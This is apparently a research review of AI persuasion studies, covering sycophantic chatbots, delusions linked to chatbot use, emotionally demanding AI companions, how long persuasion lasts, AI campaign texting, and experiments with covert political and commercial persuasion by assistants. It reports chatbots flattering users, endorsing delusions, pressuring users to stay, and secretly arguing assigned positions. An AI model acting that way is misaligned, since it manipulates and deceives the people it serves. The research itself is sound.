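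A persuader tries to move everyone towards a goal that they or their employer chose, whereas a sycophantic chatbot agrees with each user. It would tell a man who is thinking of leaving his wife that he deserves better, and tell his wife that she has been patient enough. It should therefore push people further in the direction they already lean, which makes it good at strengthening private convictions but poor at spreading a particular doctrine.

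Some experiments support this. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025), cited in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people's political views more extreme. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on personal conflicts, involving 1,604 people. Participants read an AI's response to a hypothetical dilemma in one experiment and discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight rounds in the other. Sycophantic responses made people less willing to consider their own part in the conflict and to repair the relationship.

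The measured effect of a sycophantic AI depends heavily on what it is compared with, however. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, the alternative response gave the judgement most people would give. If that judgement was critical, some of the difference came from the criticism rather than the flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In a test with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

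Their longer trial found a similar pattern. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not detectably more certain than people with the neutral one. Agreement may therefore strengthen convictions less than challenge weakens them. If so, sycophantic chatbots harm users mainly by failing to raise objections to their views.

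Sycophancy made the chatbot a more attractive adviser. People who used the sycophantic version felt more understood and were more inclined to act on its advice. They were nearly as likely to turn to it as to close friends and family. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 55 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. This gives developers a commercial reason to build sycophantic chatbots, although *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy in successive models.

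A chatbot that people like to consult could also be used to promote someone else's goal. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether sycophancy would help. In the study, 616 people in the UK either talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism or recorded their own views. Depending on the group, the chatbot maintained that feminism had not gone far enough, maintained that it had gone too far, or had no instructions about which side to take. Sycophantic conversations felt more persuasive to participants but did not change their opinions more. This is a weak test, because an AI judge rated 87 to 98 percent of the conversations as sycophantic, leaving few others for comparison. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of sycophancy as large as the whole effect of talking to the uninstructed chatbot.

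### Reported cases of delusion

In 2025, psychiatrists and journalists began to describe people whose delusions had grown during long conversations with chatbots that agreed with them. That August, Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, said he had seen 12 people that year who were hospitalized after losing touch with reality because of AI. He added that most of them also had other stressors, such as lost sleep, drug use or a mood disorder.

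Two months later, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate amounts to more than half a million people.

OpenAI's figure doesn't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many people with psychotic illness would use ChatGPT even if it had no effect on anyone's mind. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, more than four times OpenAI's rate. The two rates measure different things, since someone with schizophrenia may show no sign of it in a given week. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how many of the users in OpenAI's figure would have been well, or less ill, without the chatbot.

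Individual cases can't establish whether a chatbot caused someone's mania or delusions. Mania often brings sleepless nights, grand plans and a strong urge to talk, so spending ten hours a day with a chatbot may be a symptom of the illness rather than its cause. People also built delusions around radio and television long before chatbots existed. A transcript can show that a chatbot endorsed a delusion, which is a serious failure whatever its effect, but not what would have happened if the chatbot had disagreed.

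A sudden change in a widely used model could provide better evidence, because it affects many users at once regardless of their health. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that it described as "noticeably more sycophantic". According to Frantzi and colleagues, the updated model tended to validate doubts, fuel anger and reinforce negative emotions. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which left little time for an illness to develop or for anyone to measure it.

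The month-long trials can't show whether chatbots cause rare crises either. If a chatbot triggered a crisis in one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 people would probably include no cases. Kirk and colleagues found no average effect on emotional health, which is compatible with severe harm to a few people. They accept that the risk may be greater for vulnerable users.

### Outside ties and growing commitments

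Recruiters benefited when newcomers had few people around to object. A chatbot may weaken a user's outside ties simply by being useful. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. Those with the longer break became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The reduction in loneliness was still detectable two weeks after they resumed using AI.

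Most participants had used AI mainly for practical tasks, so attachment is unlikely to explain the result. Some said that during the break they asked other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. But participants knew which group they were in, so those who expected the break to improve their social lives may have made more effort to see friends.

Sycophantic chatbots seem to affect how people feel about their friends more than how often they see them. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one, but rated their satisfaction with those interactions slightly lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. This is a much weaker effect than the separation from friends and family that some groups demanded of their members.

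An AI companion can also comment directly on the people in a user's life. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one user recalled that when her parents didn't support her going to a concert, her companion told her they might not understand how precious that kind of emotional fulfilment was to her. A human friend might well say the same, but would usually have other loyalties and perhaps know the parents.

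Users in the same study described companions that often expressed needs of their own, including one that constantly asked for reassurance that the user loved him. Some users felt responsible for their companion's wellbeing and under pressure to stay. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* likewise argues that companions draw on people's urge to give care as well as their need to receive it. Comforting a companion that seems to need it is similar to the small commitments that a recruit to a religious group might make, such as cooking for other members or helping to recruit strangers. However, the users' accounts are recollections and cannot show how common such messages are or whether they keep people from leaving.

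### Communities of users

A chatbot alone cannot give a user fellow believers, but users can find one another. Fang and colleagues mention a Reddit community of 2.3 million members about AI companions. Joining takes one click, so the membership count is weak evidence of how many members are attached to a chatbot or to each other.

Smaller communities are more like what sociologists call a group. *"My Boyfriend is AI"* (Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) studied one for people with AI partners. Members posted about their relationships, which some marked with wedding rings, and supported each other when an update changed a partner's personality. They treat each other's relationships as real. But each member has a different partner, and the community has no shared doctrine to convert anyone to.

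Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes something closer to a shared belief. Lopez collected posts from Reddit and other sites in which people shared their chatbots' messages, often about spirals, recursion and AI rights. Some people also posted prompts that others could paste into their own chatbots to produce a similar character. The messages may have been similar partly because many came from the same model.

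Public posts are weak evidence of conversion. Readers cannot tell from them how many people were behind the accounts, how much of the text chatbots wrote, or what the users believed before. They also cannot tell whether the community persuaded anyone or only attracted people whose chatbots had already convinced them. Lopez mostly documents posting, which takes far less commitment than moving into a communal house or selling flowers on the street for a church.

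## How long effects last and whether repeated conversations add up

Recruiters for small religious groups often saw newcomers every day for weeks, but most experiments on AI persuasion measure its effect minutes after a single conversation. A chatbot could raise the same subject with the same person hundreds of times. How much this repetition would matter depends on three possibilities that are easy to confuse.

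- **Persistence:** one conversation changes a person's mind, and some of the change remains later.
- **Maintenance:** the change fades, but further conversations restore it.
- **Accumulation:** each further conversation moves the person beyond the point the last one reached.

The total effect of repeated conversations depends heavily on whether later ones add as much as the first. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40 percent of that remains after four weeks, so about a fifth of the effect fades each week. If the person has one conversation a week and each adds 10 points, the total effect approaches 49 points. If each conversation adds *e* points and a share *r* of the effect survives until the next, the total approaches *e*/(1 − *r*). But if each weekly conversation adds only half as much as the one before, the total peaks at 13 points, just after the second conversation,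 and then declines.

### Effects weeks and months later

The table shows how much of each effect remained in studies of human and AI persuaders. In one of the AI studies, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a chatbot argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. In another, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it either favourably or in a balanced way. An asterisk marks an effect that chance could easily explain.

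| Persuasion | Source | First measured effect | Later effect | Time of later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep canvass, immigration policy | Kalla and Broockman | 0.11 *d* (after a week) | 0.08 *d* | 4.5 months on average |
| Campaign canvass, Ohio Senate race | Kalla and Broockman | 5.9 percentage points | −0.2* | A later survey |
| Motivational interviewing, substance use | Cochrane | 0.48 *d* | 0.12 *d** | Long term |
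| AI, UK political issues | Hackenburg and colleagues | About 9 points | 36–42% of the effect | 1 month |
| AI, social media | Velez and colleagues | 0.17 *d* | 0.10 *d* | 3 weeks |
| AI, conspiracy theories | Costello and colleagues | 16.8 points | No detectable change | 2 months |
| AI, UK policy | *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5–10 months |
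| Human persuaders, UK policy | *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | 7.3 points | 0.4 points* | 5–10 months |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable, because they come from the same experiments. The deep canvass seems to have kept nearly three-quarters of its effect, but its first survey came a week after the visit, when some of the effect may already have faded. The AI experiments first measured effects within minutes. The Ohio figures also use a different unit.

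The motivational interviewing figures come from different trials and measure drinking and drug use, which people may resume for reasons that have little to do with a change of opinion. Results for exercise show a similar decline. *Effectiveness of behavioural interventions with motivational interviewing on physical activity outcomes* found that people were more active for up to a year, with a trend towards smaller effects over time, and no clear evidence of a benefit after that.

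Researchers also use "lasting" for different periods. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the follow-up came about two weeks later and included only 47 people. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), a chatbot argued for a middle position on US support for Ukraine with people on both sides, and its effect on their opinions was still detectable after 29 days.

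Walter disguised the follow-up as an unrelated survey, much as canvassing researchers do. However, the comparison chatbot had instructions to make people more confident in their original views, so some of the measured difference could have come from that chatbot.

### Up to ten months after the expert comparison

The longest follow-up of AI persuasion is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone from their four experiments to take another survey. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people, just over two-thirds of the original participants, rated their views again five to ten months after their conversations (median ten).

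AI originally moved these people's opinions by 12.9 points, and human persuaders moved them by 7.3. The later effects were 1.9 points for AI (interval 0.4 to 3.3) and 0.4 points for humans (interval −1.1 to 1.9). AI's lead over humans had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

AI persuasion kept 14 percent of its initial effect and human persuasion kept 5 percent, but this is not good evidence that AI persuasion lasts longer, because both intervals include values as high as a quarter. AI's remaining effect may have been larger only because its initial effect was larger.

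About four and a half months after their conversation, people from the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation. AI had originally raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers, but the difference was now 1.4 pence (interval −2.2 to 5.0). An appeal can therefore raise money on the day without making people noticeably more generous months later.

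The researchers did not preregister the follow-up by publishing a plan in advance, so they had more freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the data. They limited that freedom by using the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments. People who had talked with AI were about as likely to return as people who had talked with humans, and AI's lead on policy remained when the researchers adjusted for people who did not return.

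The remaining 1.9 points probably reflect real changes of opinion, because someone who raised their rating to please the researchers would have little reason to do so again ten months later. The other 11 points are harder to interpret, and may include both persuasion that faded and ratings that were only polite from the start.

Persuasion also seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 60 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o had disappeared after a month. If AI's 12.9-point effect had shrunk at that rate every month, less than 0.2 points would have remained after five months. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

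### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

The effects faded much less in the conspiracy experiments. In the first experiment, about eight minutes of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.8 points more than a conversation about an unrelated topic. Costello and colleagues found no significant change in belief between the end of the conversation and follow-ups 10 days and two months later. When they assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points.

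In 2026, *Science* published an expression of concern about the study. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says that the article and its published analysis applied the rules for screening participants inconsistently, and that a coding error added extra rows to the public data. The researchers told the journal that correcting these problems did not change the direction, statistical significance or substantive size of the results.

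They posted corrected data that September in an archive titled *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The number of people in the study's main analyses fell from 2,190 to 2,044, but the summary still reports a fall in belief of about 20 percent that lasted two months. The 16.8-point and 12.7-point figures predate the correction and may change slightly. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had also reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

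These results show that a short conversation with AI can have a lasting effect, but they may not apply to political opinions. Learning that a supposed fact is false gives someone a lasting reason not to believe it again, whereas few political opinions depend on a single fact.

### Why some effects might last

According to Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people who weigh an argument carefully form more lasting opinions than people who respond to something superficial, such as an attractive speaker. Sheen (2025), in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, argues that conversation should encourage careful thinking because people have to express their views and answer objections. Sheen also cites evidence that stories can have longer-lasting effects.

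Sheen asked 632 Americans what they thought of letting people buy and sell kidneys. Most then had a short conversation with GPT-3.5, which argued in favour. It appealed to the good of society, individual rights or emotion, or told a story, such as one about a village woman who could not legally buy the kidney she needed. A control group instead wrote a paragraph explaining their own views.

Seven weeks later, only the people who had heard stories gave ratings significantly different from their original ones. This is weak evidence for Sheen's conclusion that only narrative arguments remained effective, because the change was 0.22 standard deviations with stories and 0.14 to 0.19 with the other approaches, and the differences between the groups were not significant. The AI groups combined had not changed detectably more than the control group at seven weeks (*p* = 0.20) or at 18 weeks (*p*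 = 0.15). Only 350 people were left by then, so the study could easily have missed a small lasting effect.

In a second experiment, Sheen found that people who remembered the conversation more vividly a week later had changed their opinions slightly more (a correlation of 0.12), but people who remembered the argument more accurately had not. This fits the idea that a memorable experience helps a change of opinion last, but changing one's mind may also make a conversation more memorable.

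The expert comparison is a weak test of the theory about effort. AI sent long messages almost instantly, which may have given people less opportunity to think of objections than the humans' shorter, slower messages did. If so, the theory predicts that AI's effect will fade faster than the humans'. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found no sign of this, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule it out.

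Opposing messages may also weaken an effect over time. Voters keep hearing from the other party after a canvasser leaves, whereas someone who gives up a belief about the moon landing may hear little that would revive it. But the effect of the immigration deep canvass lasted for months while President Trump campaigned against unauthorised immigrants. An opposing message that reaches everyone can lower support in both the treatment and control groups and leave the difference between them unchanged, as an attack advertisement did in the Miami experiment on transgender rights.

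An effect can also disappear without anyone returning to their earlier view, if people in the comparison group later hear the same arguments from someone else and catch up. This may partly explain why early campaign visits stop making a difference, since voters encounter most of the main arguments by election day.

An effect can also appear late because the comparison group gets worse. *The effects of motivational interviewing on patients with comorbid substance use* reports a trial in which patients admitted to a psychiatric emergency unit had either the usual treatment alone or the usual treatment plus motivational interviewing. Substance use fell by a similar amount in both groups during the first year. By two years, patients who had only the usual treatment had returned to their original level, while those who also had the interviews used substances less often. The interviews may have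 helped prevent relapse, but a benefit that appears only at the last follow-up could also be due to chance.

### Whether later conversations add less

There is very little evidence on whether several persuasive conversations have more effect than one. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that even follow-up surveys are rare in research on AI persuasion. The expert comparison, Walter and Sheen all describe the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. Participants in the expert comparison's policy experiments had about four conversations each on average, but each conversation within an experiment was about a different issue.

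The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closest to testing whether effects add up in ordinary use. The effect of hidden persuasion did not clearly build up from week to week. However, the chatbot mentioned the policy in only two or three conversations with the average participant, and never mentioned it to many participants. The experiment therefore can't show what dozens of openly persuasive conversations would do.

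Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) collected data on more intensive contact in *Talk2AI*. They randomly assigned Italian adults to one of four AI models to discuss climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. Each person had four weekly conversations with the same model on the same topic. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their views and said how they would divide a hypothetical €100 between themselves and a charity.

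From these data we can tell whether people reported less change after the fourth conversation than after the first, but not how much of the change AI caused, because nobody was assigned to conversations without AI or on an unrelated topic. The models were also instructed to point out fallacies and keep to the subject rather than to win people over to a particular position. Only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered completed everything and passed the quality checks, and those who disliked the conversations may have been more likely to leave.

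In 1979, Cacioppo and Petty reported that students agreed more with a recorded argument after hearing it three times than after hearing it once, but that agreement fell again after five. Sheen cites this work as a reason to think that repeated conversations could make a change more lasting, but the drop after five hearings also suggests a limit to how much repetition helps.

Simple factual statements seem to follow a different pattern. Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber reported in 2021 that people rated trivia statements as truer the more often they had seen them, up to 27 repetitions. Seeing a statement a second time raised its rating the most, and each further repetition added less.

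Both experiments repeated identical material, whereas a chatbot could bring a new argument each time and respond to whatever the person said last. This might keep people from getting bored, but returns could still diminish. A persuader who starts with the best arguments has only weaker ones left. People who are easy to move may also change their minds in the first conversation, so later conversations would add little.

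Repeated agreement might have even less effect than repeated argument. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which GPT-4 talked with 1,968 people to make them more confident in their political views, to make them less confident, or to discuss something non-political. The attempts to lower confidence had effects lasting up to 21 days, but the attempts to raise it had no detectable effect. A single conversation per person can't rule out an effect that builds over months, and people who were already very confident had little room to become more so.

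Daily contact with a group's members seems to matter in religious recruitment, but that evidence is observational. The argument that chatbots are dangerous because they never tire depends on repeated conversations adding up, which experiments have barely tested. If later conversations add little, a chatbot could still persuade many people, but it could not move any one of them much further than a single conversation would.

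Renewing a fading effect could still be enough to influence a decision with a known date. A chatbot that persuaded a voter in the spring could return to the subject the day before the November election, when even an effect that fades within a week would last long enough to change a vote.

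## How often persuasive conversations happen in ordinary use

A common argument for expecting chatbots to have great influence starts from the fact that they never tire. It has four premises.

1. Labour limits human persuasion, because a campaign can hold only as many conversations as it has people to hold them.
2. AI removes that limit.
3. The effects that researchers find in paid sessions also occur outside them.
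4. Those effects last, or add up over repeated conversations.

If all four are true, AI will change the opinions of whole populations.

The premises about labour are sound. François Hollande's campaign needed some 80,000 volunteers to knock on five million doors, whereas Chen and colleagues put the computing cost of a chatbot conversation at about five cents in 2025. The evidence that effects last is mixed, and almost no one has tested whether they accumulate. Researchers have given the least attention to the premise about paid sessions.

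### Receiving a message and accepting it

In John Zaller's model, people must receive a message before they can accept it, and paid study sessions ensure that they do. In ordinary life, people can receive an advertisement by doing little more than not looking away. To receive a chatbot's argument, they have to start a conversation that reaches the subject and stay long enough to hear the case. Chatbots solve the shortage of persuaders, but they don't make people want to be persuaded or even to talk about politics.

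People who follow politics closely are the most likely to discuss it with a chatbot, but they may also be harder to persuade because they tend to have the firmest opinions.

A campaign has to get strangers to talk to its chatbot before it can persuade them. An AI company with a popular chatbot already has users talking to it, but most of their conversations are unrelated to anything the company might want to persuade them of.

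### The cost of a persuaded voter

In 2025, Chen and colleagues used this model to compare chatbots with campaign advertising. Their chatbot and the teacher's video each still had an effect of about 5 percentage points after a month. Starting from that effect, the researchers estimated the cost of getting people to watch the video or talk to the chatbot outside a paid survey.

Campaign professionals told Chen and colleagues that online video advertising cost about $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 election. The researchers also asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect in a survey experiment would remain in a real advertisement. The median answer was 14 percent. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1 percent, which reduces the 5-point effect to 0.05 points, or one person persuaded per 2,000 views.

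To find out what a chatbot conversation costs, researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to one. Some of the advertisements offered $1 for doing so. The researchers compared the advertisements with Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
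|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the advertisement mainly because of the assumptions. Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect from the survey experiment but that the advertisement would keep only 1 percent. With the experts' median answer of 14 percent, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, a small fraction of the chatbot's cost. They acknowledge that their assumptions favour the chatbot, and they found that people recruited through Prolific engaged with it more readily than people recruited through Meta. A "persuaded voter" here is also someone who supports a policy in a survey, which is very different from changing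 a vote.

Chatbots have since become more persuasive. In experiments published in 2026, Chen and colleagues found that newer models in paid sessions had a larger persuasive effect than campaign advertisements, about 50% larger on immigration and more than twice as large on the minimum wage. A 50% improvement, if it lasted, would cut the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter by about a third. That reduction is small compared with the uncertainty about advertising, whose estimated cost falls from $100 to $7 when one assumption changes.

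Getting enough people to talk to a chatbot is harder. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 (0.9 percent) sent the chatbot two or more messages. If the campaign reached 130 million Americans and the same share responded, it would produce 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 voters. The 2025 study concludes that advertising is easier to scale, although it estimates that a month of YouTube advertising would persuade only 21,000 voters. That estimate again depends on the 1 percent assumption, and using the median answer instead would raise it to about 290,000.

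### Campaigns that text with AI

In the 2026 US midterm elections, a growing number of campaigns used chatbots to text voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. One was the campaign of a West Virginia Democrat who called himself "personally pretty against AI". A human nearly always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). Convos, a company that sells such a system, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and with roughly 50 by July 2026. A Republican operative quoted in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) expected AI agents to phone voters and try to persuade them.

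Few voters replied when two organisations texted them. Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, the group Defend Our Courts used Convos to send texts supporting the candidate Chris Taylor to more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. It told Wisconsin Public Radio that just over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9 percent. Another company, Vector Political, told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every 100 texts. These are the organisations' own figures, but they are close to the response to the Meta advertisement.

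If every person who responded in Wisconsin had a full conversation, and each conversation had the lasting 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, the chatbot would have persuaded about 500 people. The number could be higher because undecided voters might be easier to persuade, or lower because some of those who responded may have sent only one message.

Canvassers reach a much larger share of their lists. The group that visited Wisconsin voters for Barack Obama in 2008 reached 20 percent of them, about 20 times the share who answered the texts. Texting is so cheap that it may still be worth the money when few people respond, but the number of voters limits how far a campaign can make up for the low response by texting more people. It could text the same people again, though many already ignore campaign messages because they get so many.

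### Whether people mind talking to a campaign's chatbot

In *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* (Campaigns & Elections), Convos co-founder Andrew Missey says some people are more inclined to reply when they know they are texting an AI. He calls this evidence anecdotal, but an experiment suggests that AI at least doesn't deter people.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name an issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about an opposing campaign that wanted to talk with them. The researchers randomly varied whether the conversation would be with a human or a chatbot, and whether its purpose was to inform or to persuade. The table shows the effect of each change on seven-point scales. An asterisk marks an effect that chance could easily explain.

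| Outcome | Chatbot instead of human, US | Chatbot instead of human, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02* | −0.03* | −0.18* | −0.23 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Threat to freedom of opinion | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Bad opinion of the organisation | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
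| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

People disapproved of the chatbot but were as willing to talk to it as to a human. In the UK, it was relatively more attractive to people who usually avoid political conversations. Average willingness was just below the middle of the scale in both countries. If people acted on such answers, far more than 1 percent would reply to campaign texts. Saying yes to an imagined conversation takes no time, so the experiment is better evidence of how people judge campaigns that use chatbots than of how many people will talk to the chatbots.

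Those judgements could lose a campaign more support than its chatbot gains, because everyone who receives the text can think less of the sender, while only the people who reply can be persuaded. Nobody has measured whether this happens with real texts, which people may just delete.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

An AI company's users start conversations with its chatbot every day, so the company doesn't need to advertise to get them. Velez and colleagues tested how much a company could achieve by secretly instructing its chatbot to argue for a political position.

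The researchers built a general-purpose assistant with web search, voice and image features that ran on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In the summer of 2026, they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. New users could give the assistant a summary of their preferences from the chatbot they normally used. For four weeks, participants used the assistant for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, so that they would be familiar with it before any persuasion began.

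The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups:

- **Hidden persuasion** (1,422 people): for eight weeks, the assistant argued against the person's own view on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- **No persuasion** (1,106 people): the assistant had no such instruction.
- **One open conversation** (632 people): the assistant had no such instruction, but in the final survey a chatbot openly argued against the person's view on basic income.

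The assistant's hidden instruction was to look for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes, automation and poverty. It could then mention basic income as an idea people were discussing and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. If no opening arose, it was not to raise the subject. The researchers paid every participant $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

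Opportunities to bring up basic income were much rarer than the researchers had expected. People in the hidden persuasion group had 92,308 conversations, and the assistant raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and put suggestions for economic questions on the home page. They made these changes in all three groups to keep the comparison fair. By the end, 60 percent of the hidden persuasion group had encountered basic income. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without the changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

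The hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval from almost zero to 0.069), about a tenth as much as the single open conversation, which moved them by 0.36. A company that had one open conversation with about 9 percent of its users (0.034 ÷ 0.36) would therefore move its users' average attitudes as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion would, at least on the day of the conversation.

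Seven weekly surveys during the experiment, each with one question on basic income, detected no effect. The estimates stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations, even though the total number of people who had encountered the argument grew each week.

### Why the hidden effect was so small

The rarity of persuasive conversations explains only part of the result. If the 40 percent of people who never encountered basic income in conversation were unaffected, the average effect on the others was 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations. Some mentions did not clearly argue the assigned side, so Velez and colleagues counted only people with at least one conversation that did. The hidden instruction raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, and Velez and colleagues estimate that the average effect on them was 0.068 standard deviations.

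By either estimate, the people exposed to hidden persuasion moved less than a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. Limited exposure then cut the average effect roughly in half. Even if the assistant had raised basic income with everyone, its average effect would probably have stayed below 0.1 standard deviations.

The persuasion was weak partly because it was brief. The sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. They also appeared in the middle of a conversation about something else, such as a budget or a job application, which may have interested the user more.

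Fading probably contributed too, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many people in the other group had last encountered the argument days or weeks before. Among people who had a suitable opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those exposed was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomise who had an opening in those 24 hours.

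More exposure did not seem to increase persuasion. The researchers used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings for persuasion each person would provide. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further. This is a weak test of repetition because the difference was only about one short mention.

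### What a more determined company could do

Arguing more often and at greater length is the obvious way to increase the effect, but users might notice. Even with the restrained version, people rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the group that had no persuasion did, by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that hidden persuasion could drive customers away. The evidence for this is weak, because people in the hidden persuasion group sent about as many messages as everyone else. Participants were paid to use the assistant, which may have kept them there, so we can't tell from the experiment how many would have left a free or paid commercial product.

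Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to everyday subjects such as work and money. Other issues would have given the assistant far fewer openings. Immigration came up in 0.3 percent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for economic problems. The payments and the home-page suggestions also created more openings than ordinary use would.

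Other features of the study may have made persuasion harder. The assistant could use only a sentence or two, and the researchers gave it instructions instead of training it to persuade. A company could remove that limit, train its chatbot to persuade, or slant the sources it cites. It could also favour one party's view across hundreds of subjects, though this would give outsiders more chances to detect the bias. Participants had used the assistant for only a month and had agreed to a study in which they might encounter persuasive information, so they may have been more wary than people using a chatbot they have trusted for years. Fewer than one in 1,000 invited voters enrolled, and those who did were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general.

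One experiment on one issue can't establish the net effect of these differences. Even a small effect can matter when a company has many users. Among ten million users, the estimated shift of 1 percentage point in support for a monthly payment would amount to 100,000 people, far more than a campaign could expect to persuade by texting a million voters. But the interval around that estimate includes zero, and the effect would probably be smaller on an issue more familiar than basic income.

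### When users raise the subject themselves

A chatbot doesn't have to look for an opening to persuade when the user raises the subject. Velez and colleagues created this situation in their earlier social media test by paying people to discuss the subject with the assistant. The one-sided version had hidden instructions to argue that social media benefits mental health. Its effect of 0.17 standard deviations was about two and a half times the estimated effect of hidden persuasion on those who encountered the argument about basic income. The assistant hid its aim in both cases, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the weaker effect for basic income. When the conversation was already about social media, the assistant could argue at length. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, the effect had shrunk to an undetectable 0.03 standard deviations. They had not preregistered this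 test, and it can't show how often people would bring up social media without being paid.

Shopping provides many more opportunities for persuasion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites industry estimates that 30 to 45 percent of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive after the study, using either a search page or one of five leading AI models. Without telling participants, they randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

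The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book. The last column gives their average score for spotting the promotion. A participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| Way of choosing | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
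| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
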